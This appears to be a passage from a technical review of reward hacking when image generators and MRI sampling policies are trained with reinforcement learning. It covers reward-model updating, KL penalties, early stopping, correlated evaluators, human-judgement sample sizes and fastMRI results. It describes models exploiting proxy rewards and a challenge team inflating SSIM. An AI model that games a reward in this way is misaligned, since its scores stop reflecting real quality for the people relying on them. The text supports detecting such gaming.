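A fixed reward model never learns about the exploits the policy finds. The updated face reward model avoided this by learning to rank true photographs above the system's latest outputs. Mao and colleagues apply the same idea to text-to-image generation. A prompt has no single correct picture, so they use eight reference images per prompt, all generated by a stronger model, Qwen-Image.

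The generator trains with GRPO on PickScore. Whenever its pictures have a higher average reward than the reference images, Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of possible hacking and train the reward model to tell the two sets apart. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{reference}}[\log R(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{generator}}[\log(1-R(x))]$$

If a given kind of picture makes up a fraction $q$ of the reference images and $p$ of the generated ones, the reward that minimises this loss is $q/(q+p)$. If oversaturated pictures make up 1% of the references and 9% of the outputs, their reward falls toward 0.1. The reward for an exploit therefore falls as it becomes more common in the outputs. In practice the reward model changes less than this, because Mao and colleagues retrain only its last two image-processing layers.

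The new model's final PickScore was 22.78, almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but twelve human experts preferred the new model's image quality in 70% of comparisons. Two models with nearly equal rewards can evidently differ a lot in quality. The evaluation used 100 prompts for each reward.

A fixed rule scores text accuracy, so there is no reward model to retrain. Mao and colleagues instead added a reward for CLIP similarity to a reference image. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, and evaluators preferred the new images to Flow-GRPO's on aesthetics in 85% of comparisons.

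Some bias remained. The model trained on PickScore beat the starting model on aesthetics in 73% of comparisons but lost some image quality. The model trained on text accuracy matched its prompts better in 78% of comparisons but lost some aesthetic appeal.

Mao and colleagues therefore also tried a reward without a preference model. They attached a small classifier to DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, and trained it to distinguish reference images from generated ones, using both the whole image and randomly chosen patches. The resulting generator beat the starting model on quality, match with the prompt and aesthetics, where it won 72% of comparisons. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 even though no reward measured it directly.

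This approach rewards resemblance to the reference images instead of a high score from a preference model, but resemblance is also a proxy. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. If the references all have the same flaw, nothing trains the reward model to penalise it. Evaluators preferred the DINOv2 version to ordinary training on the reference images in more than 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality, so copying the references does not explain the whole gain.

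### Stopping early

Early stopping is easy to implement and can prevent a late collapse, such as the one after 1,200 steps in Hong and colleagues' HPS run. It can't remove faults that appear at the same time as the improvements. It also needs a signal for when to stop, which the training reward usually can't provide because it keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule gives a guarantee only if you already know how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

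In an idealised model, stopping early and adding a penalty are the same thing. Suppose each output has its own adjustable probability and training follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. After training for time $t$, the policy is

$$\pi_t(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This is the best policy under a penalty of strength $1/t$. Stopping at $t=10$ would give the same 2% of exploits as a penalty of strength 0.1.

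*Flow-GRPO* found that the penalty and early stopping are not equivalent in practice. Its penalised runs reached the same reward as the unpenalised runs but produced better images, which stopping an unpenalised run early would not have achieved. This is probably because a real network doesn't adjust each output separately, so an update that makes text more legible can also change colours or backgrounds. If these changes don't affect the reward, the penalty can undo them without lowering it, while early stopping only limits how many accumulate.

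### Is reinforcement learning exploited less than direct gradients?

Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on large-scale training of diffusion models, in which Zhang, Tzeng and others suggested that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. This explanation is plausible for errors that need thousands of coordinated pixel changes.

But gradients that pass through a generator don't necessarily produce invisible patterns. Clark and colleagues trained a diffusion model so that a classifier would label its pictures of mice and dogs as cats. The animals kept their shapes but gained cat-like fur. A policy gradient could in principle find the same exploit, because even a slightly more cat-like texture would raise the reward.

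The experiments don't show which type of method is more prone to reward hacking. In Shen and colleagues' face videos, GRPO raised the reward less than the gradient method did, so it had less opportunity to hack. In the CLIP-IQA experiment, GRPO raised the reward more than ReFL and also did more damage. DRaFT usually optimises the reward much further than DDPO in the same number of steps, so worse pictures from DRaFT at that stage may simply reflect more optimisation. Comparing the two at the same reward, as Yan and colleagues did for other methods, would be a better test.

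### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Rare exploits, and drift that doesn't affect the reward | Exploits that are already fairly common; heavy-tailed errors | Longer training or smaller gains; a strength to tune |
| Scaling back the added weights | Extreme changes in style | Exploits that survive at a moderate setting | Part of the improvement; someone must choose the setting |
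| Several rewards | Exploits that at least one reward penalises | Flaws that every reward ignores | More scoring; weights to tune |
| A reward for avoiding artefacts | Many visible structural defects | Believable mistakes, and defects the judge model can't perceive | About 200 labelled pictures, an extra model, sometimes lower attractiveness |
| A target for each prompt | Pressure to exceed what good pictures of that subject can score | Bad pictures that reach the frontier | About 12% more time before training and 3% more per step |
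| Preference reward only in the middle steps | Much of the exaggerated detail and lost variety | Over-optimisation late in training | Extra computation to detect the stages |
| Updating the reward model | Exploits that have become common in the outputs | Flaws in the reference images; bias that retraining doesn't remove | Reference images and a second model to train |
| Early stopping | Late collapse | Faults that appear early | Any later gains; a trustworthy signal for when to stop |

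## How can one tell a real improvement from a higher score?

Early stopping requires a reliable signal, as does checking whether any other remedy has worked. Four kinds of test are available, listed here in order of increasing strength and effort.

| Test | Cost | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out metric similar to the reward | A little computation | Exploits peculiar to the reward | It has many of the same errors as the reward |
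| Metric built on a different principle | Somewhat more computation, sometimes a true image | Exploits that work on one family of scores | It has errors of its own, which may favour one of the models |
| Blind human comparison | Hours of people's time | Visible defects that no metric registers | Too few judgements; mistakes nobody can see without the true image |
| Performance on the task | Labelled data or experts | Loss of the information the task needs | It covers only the tasks tested |

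### Why a second metric may agree with the first

Metrics with different names can be built on the same network. *ROCM* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to fast image generators, evaluates pictures with six scores. Four of them (CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score) are built on CLIP, and the other two on a similar network called BLIP. Hong and colleagues explain that PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences, while Aesthetic Score is a small network that takes CLIP's features as input. If CLIP produces almost the same features for a straight and a bent tennis racket, scores computed from those features will differ little between the two.

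Shared training data can have a similar effect, as it probably did with the face classifiers that Ho and colleagues tested.

A small example shows how misleading this can be. Let an output's quality be $Q$, with variance $v$. The reward is $Q+E_1$ and the held-out metric is $Q+E_2$. The errors have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and do not depend on quality. Everything is normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with a reward of $s$, average quality is $vs/(v+1)$, by the earlier formula for noisy scores, and the average held-out score is

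$$\mathbb{E}[Q+E_2]=\frac{v+\rho}{v+1}\,s$$

Suppose training moves the policy to outputs with a reward of 2. Early in training, outputs may differ a lot in quality, so let $v=1$. Later, when nearly all of them are decent, let $v=0.1$.

| Correlation between errors | Held-out score, $v=1$ (true quality 1.00) | Held-out score, $v=0.1$ (true quality 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
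| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.82 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the held-out score rises as much as quality does, on average. If their correlation is 0.9, the held-out score rises by nearly the same amount in both cases, although the real gain is more than five times as large in the first. The held-out score can also rise while quality falls. If $v=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and both errors have a covariance of −0.2 with quality, so that worse outputs tend to be overrated, the held-out score rises to 1.71 and quality drops to −0.29.

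Adding more metrics of the same kind helps less than one might expect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study groups of judges whose scores are averaged. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten metrics with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

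Judges can all agree on a higher score even when the pictures are no better. If every judge gives oversaturated pictures one extra point, the scores are the same as if those pictures really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. That requires an outside measurement. A single stronger judge is an imperfect one, because its own mistakes look like an error shared by all the other judges. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measurements with unrelated errors, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

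### Two judges that were wrong in opposite directions

A metric that works on a different principle from the reward is less likely to share the reward's errors, but it may share errors with another part of the experiment. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first was to train the model with Flow-GRPO, using a reward from an object detector that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. The second was to draw 16 pictures from the original model and have a vision-language model pick one.

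Three people judged the results for 398 prompts without knowing which model had made each picture. Two automatic judges, neither of which was used as the reward or the picker, graded the same pictures.

| Judged by | Best of 16 from the original model | One picture from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% correct | 75.9% correct |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |

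The detector showed about twice the gap that people found, and the vision-language judge showed none. The detector, which resembles the reward, passed 90% of the trained model's correct pictures but only 79% of the correct ones picked from the original model. The vision-language judge, which resembles the picker, accepted 35% of the picker's wrong choices, compared with 19% of the trained model's wrong pictures. The picker had ranked each of its choices above 15 alternatives, so the mistakes left in them were often ones that similar models miss. Two other vision-language judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong picks in the same way.

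After correction for the number of tests in the study, only the vision-language judge's difference from people was still statistically significant. Even so, anyone relying on a single judge could have reached either conclusion. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge that differs from both the reward and the picker, or checking by hand.

The human labels also show where training on the detector produced a real improvement. On the 79 prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, the trained model's single picture was correct 92% of the time. A person searching through eight pictures from the original model found a correct one for 52% of these prompts. On the other prompts, the best of 16 pictures from the original model was about as good as one picture from the trained model.

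Judge models can also be poor at predicting how people rank good pictures. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), five experts ranked the outputs of eight models on 200 samples. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.12 for a GPT judge, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.05 for Qwen. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, but much of the disagreement between judges and experts must come from the judge models.

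### How many judgements are enough?

Blind comparison is the usual way to check whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. Raters should not know which system made which picture, and the pictures should be placed left or right at random. For restoration, raters should also see the true image.

Small studies often miss real differences. Bhatnagar originally planned a human check on only 80 prompts. On those prompts, the trained model led by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.3 points behind to 8.8 ahead. On all 398 prompts, it led by 5.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 10.3 ahead. Lee (2026) finds in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that most comparisons in large preference datasets have such small margins that they need far more judgements than researchers usually collect. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

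Suppose people choose between two checkpoints, with no ties. An 80% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 50 independent judgements if the true split is 70 to 30, about 200 if it is 60 to 40, and about 780 if it is 55 to 45. Repeated judgements of the same picture are not independent, so more of them are needed.

### Maximum differentiation

Since human judgements are expensive, it makes sense to collect them for pictures that can prove a metric wrong. To build such pictures, Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, start with a photograph and add random noise. A program then makes two versions of the noisy image, one with the highest SSIM it can reach and one with the lowest, while keeping the squared error the same. People see both versions beside the original and choose the better one.

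At each step the program follows the gradient of SSIM, minus the part that would change the squared error. If $M_1$ is the metric held fixed and $M_2$ the one being pushed, the direction is

$$\nabla M_2-\frac{\nabla M_2\cdot\nabla M_1}{\lVert\nabla M_1\rVert^2}\,\nabla M_1$$

If people consistently prefer one of the two images, squared error has failed, because it gives both the same score. The program then holds SSIM fixed and pushes squared error up and down. A pair that looks equally good proves little, since the search may have stopped before reaching the most extreme images.

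In Wang and Simoncelli's illustration, two images had the same mean squared error of 1,024, but one still looked very good while the other had lost many of the photograph's important structures. In the pair with equal SSIM, both images had obvious artefacts, but in one the damage was concentrated in a few places, where it was extremely noticeable. SSIM averages over the whole image, so severe damage to a small area can lower the score no more than mild damage everywhere.

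The main experiment used ten photographs at ten noise levels, which gave 200 pairs of images with either equal squared error or equal SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, judged each pair twice. At low noise levels, they could not tell the images in either kind of pair apart. At medium and high levels, they distinguished the pairs with equal squared error far more reliably than those with equal SSIM, on which they often disagreed with one another. SSIM was therefore the better of two faulty metrics. Ordinary rating datasets also favour SSIM over squared error but, unlike this test, they don't show what kind of image each metric gets wrong.

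Later versions select examples instead of building them. Ma's *Group MAD Competition* compared 16 image-quality metrics on 94,880 distorted images, and people judged only the pairs that tested the metrics most strongly. In *JLD* (2026), ten people judged 40 trials on which perceptual metrics disagreed. DISTS matched the majority in 14 of 26 decided trials, about what guessing would give, and the paper's own metric matched it in 24 of 28. These figures don't measure either metric's accuracy on ordinary images, because the trials were chosen for disagreement.

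Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the idea to ten reward models for text. For each pair of models, they took the ten cases out of 5,000 on which the two disagreed most, or 450 in all. The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard test. One model that did well there came last, agreeing with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, in 25% of its cases. Because the judge was not a person but another model, any errors it shares with some of the reward models would favour them.

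Selecting pairs the same way would work during a training run. Researchers could show people pairs of outputs that score equally on a held-out metric but very differently on the reward, and ask which they prefer. If people no longer prefer the output with the higher reward, the reward no longer adds useful information about those outputs.

### Magnetic resonance imaging: does the scan show the disease?

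Medical scans offer an unusually clear test of whether an image is better for its task, because they exist to support a diagnosis. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies on a grid called k-space, usually one line at a time, and a computer turns these measurements into a picture. Measuring fewer lines makes the scan faster, but the computer then has to fill in the missing data.

Reinforcement learning can choose which line to measure next. Pineda, Basu and colleagues (2020), in *Active MR k-space Sampling with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for knee scans with a fixed reconstruction model and beat earlier methods over a wide range of scan speeds. *MASC* (2026), designed for patients with metal implants, rewards each new line for the improvement it brings:

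$$r_t=\alpha\big[Q(I_{t+1},I^*)-Q(I_t,I^*)\big]\qquad Q=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{SSIM}+\lambda_2\,(1-\mathrm{NMSE})$$

Here $I_t$ is the reconstruction after $t$ lines, $I^*$ is the true image and NMSE is a normalised squared error. As in Yu and colleagues' toolchain, the rewards add up to the total gain, here in $Q$.

The two fastMRI challenges provide the best evidence on whether a high SSIM means that a doctor can see the disease. Teams in these challenges reconstructed images from incomplete scans, using systems trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

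*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 competition in which seven radiologists ranked the four entries with the highest SSIM in each of three tracks. SSIM scores matched the radiologists' rankings fairly well. In two tracks, the radiologists had a clear favourite, which also had the highest SSIM. In the third, the entries' scores were almost identical, between 0.927 and 0.928, and the radiologists disagreed about which was best.

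Yet in that third track, with a quarter of the usual measurements, a small bony growth on one patient's knee was invisible in all four reconstructions. Knoll and colleagues note that any reconstruction method might have lost the growth with that few measurements. With an eighth of the measurements, a torn meniscus did not show up properly in any of the leading entries, whose scores averaged about 0.90. The radiologists were ranking image quality, not making diagnoses.

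In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, six radiologists ranked how well each entry showed the disease in brain scans. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, report that the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating in 16 of 18 cases. All five finalist teams had trained their networks directly on SSIM or MS-SSIM, sometimes with a small pixel-error term. SSIM was therefore still a good measure for choosing a winner, even after the entrants had optimised it.

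SSIM was much less useful for deciding whether an image was safe to use. Some reconstructions showed blood vessels or brain folds that did not exist, and others made an abnormality look normal. Muckley and colleagues state that these images had high SSIM scores. In the track that used an eighth of the measurements, the winning team's average SSIM was 0.952, but several radiologists said that none of the track's images would be acceptable.

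Some teams in the challenges also optimised SSIM in ways that do nothing for patients. The reference images had noise in the empty air around the head, and this noise affected the SSIM score. One team in 2019 used a separate network to put noise back into its reconstructions. A team in 2020 instead set the background almost to zero and lost about 0.3 points of SSIM.

### Rewarding the diagnosis

If the purpose is diagnosis, one can reward that instead. *The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic* (2024) proposed reinforcement learning that picks measurements for each patient in order to detect disease, with no reconstructed image as the goal. Yen, Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction*, trained a similar system, called ASMR, with PPO. A classifier learned to detect disease from incomplete scans, and the researchers then froze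 it. After each new measurement the reward was

$$R=\log q(y\mid s_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the scan so far, $y$ is the correct diagnosis and $q$ is the classifier's probability for it.

ASMR used only 8% of k-space, yet on 6 of 8 tasks it came within 2% of a classifier that had the full scan. Yen and colleagues also compared it with an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewarded reconstruction quality. ASMR's AUC, the chance that a diseased scan gets a higher score than a healthy one, was 2.9 points higher on knees and 7 points higher on brains. The two methods differ in more than their rewards, but the result fits the view that the measurements that make the best-looking image are not always the best for finding disease.

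This reward is also a classifier's confidence, which optimisation can inflate. It is safer here for two reasons. The policy can only choose among real measurements of the patient, so it cannot create a pattern that fools the classifier. The final test also compares the predictions with annotations of scans the policy never trained on, so confident mistakes lower the test result.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making*, extended the reward to cover two questions in order, first whether a knee has a disease and then how severe it is. In most settings, they report the highest AUC among methods that use incomplete scans. *Frequency-Hierarchical Active k-Space Sampling for Diagnostic MRI* (2026), which also targets diagnosis, reports that in early experiments the classifier and the policy scaled their inputs differently, which silently corrupted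 the reward partway through each scan.

A better task result can still have the wrong explanation. The main argument for using reinforcement learning in MRI acquisition was that it adapts to each patient. In *Disentangling Policy Design in Task-Driven MRI Acquisition*, Puglisi, Jaubert and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing policies that received the patient's measurements with policies given only the number of steps taken, which had to learn one sequence for everybody. On three diagnostic tasks, with five training runs each, the patient's data gave no consistent advantage. They then repeated the comparison with ASMR's own code. A version given only the remaining measurement budget matched or beat the original on all three knee conditions.

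ASMR's original comparison used a weaker shared sequence, built by a simple search. The improvement over older methods may be real, but it seems to come from learning a good sequence for the disease, not from tailoring it to each patient.

The same study also let scans stop once the classifier was confident enough. At a threshold of 95%, images with a torn meniscus took 30.2 measurements on average, and those without took 9.9. But tear-free images from the part of the knee where tears usually occur took 26.4. Much of the saving evidently came from images of places where a tear was unlikely.

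All these diagnostic experiments started with complete scans and removed data afterwards. A real scanner adds physical constraints. A scan planned around a torn meniscus may also leave out data a doctor needs to notice a different problem.

### Monitoring a training run

The procedure here is a judgement based on these experiments, not a tested recipe.

1. Before training, score the starting model on every measure, along with real photographs or human captions. Write down the stopping rule, and set aside some inputs for a final test.
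2. Plot the average reward, a similar held-out metric, and at least one metric built on a different principle. For restoration, include both a full-reference and a no-reference metric. For captions, plot false statements and omissions separately. Add the variety of the outputs and simple properties such as caption length or colour saturation, which often change first.
3. Plot these curves against the distance from the starting model ($\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$) as well as the training step, since a fast run can travel a long way in few steps.
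4. Send samples to people at regular distances, and also whenever the reward keeps rising while a metric of a different kind falls, or when it passes the score of real photographs. Use random outputs to measure quality, and look separately at the outputs with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely to appear.
5. Compare each checkpoint with the last one that people approved. A policy that is already getting worse may still beat the starting model by a wide margin.

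| Reward | Other evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Other metrics steady or rising, people prefer the new checkpoint | Continue |
| Rising | One metric falls, people still prefer the new checkpoint | Continue, and find out what that metric is reacting to |
| Rising | Metrics of different kinds fall together, or variety drops sharply | Pause and ask people |
| Rising | People prefer the older checkpoint, or task accuracy falls by more than the noise | Stop and go back to the older checkpoint |
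| Rising | People can't tell the checkpoints apart after several hundred judgements | Stop, since further training adds risk for little gain |

A fall in one metric is not enough reason to stop a run, because SSIM can fall when a restoration becomes more realistic. A clearer warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while the pictures match the prompt less well. *MIRA* (2025) optimised pictures for darkness and plotted this reward beside CLIPScore. Stopping earlier would have given a lower reward but a better match with the prompt.

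Choosing the strength of a KL penalty also requires comparing actual preference across several runs. When *ROCM* weakened its penalty, actual preference rose to a peak and then declined. The run with the weakest penalty is therefore not a safe choice, even if it has the highest reward.

Choosing a checkpoint from these curves favours checkpoints that look better than they are because of errors in the curves. The final comparison should therefore use the inputs set aside at the start, and preferably people who had no part in choosing the checkpoint.
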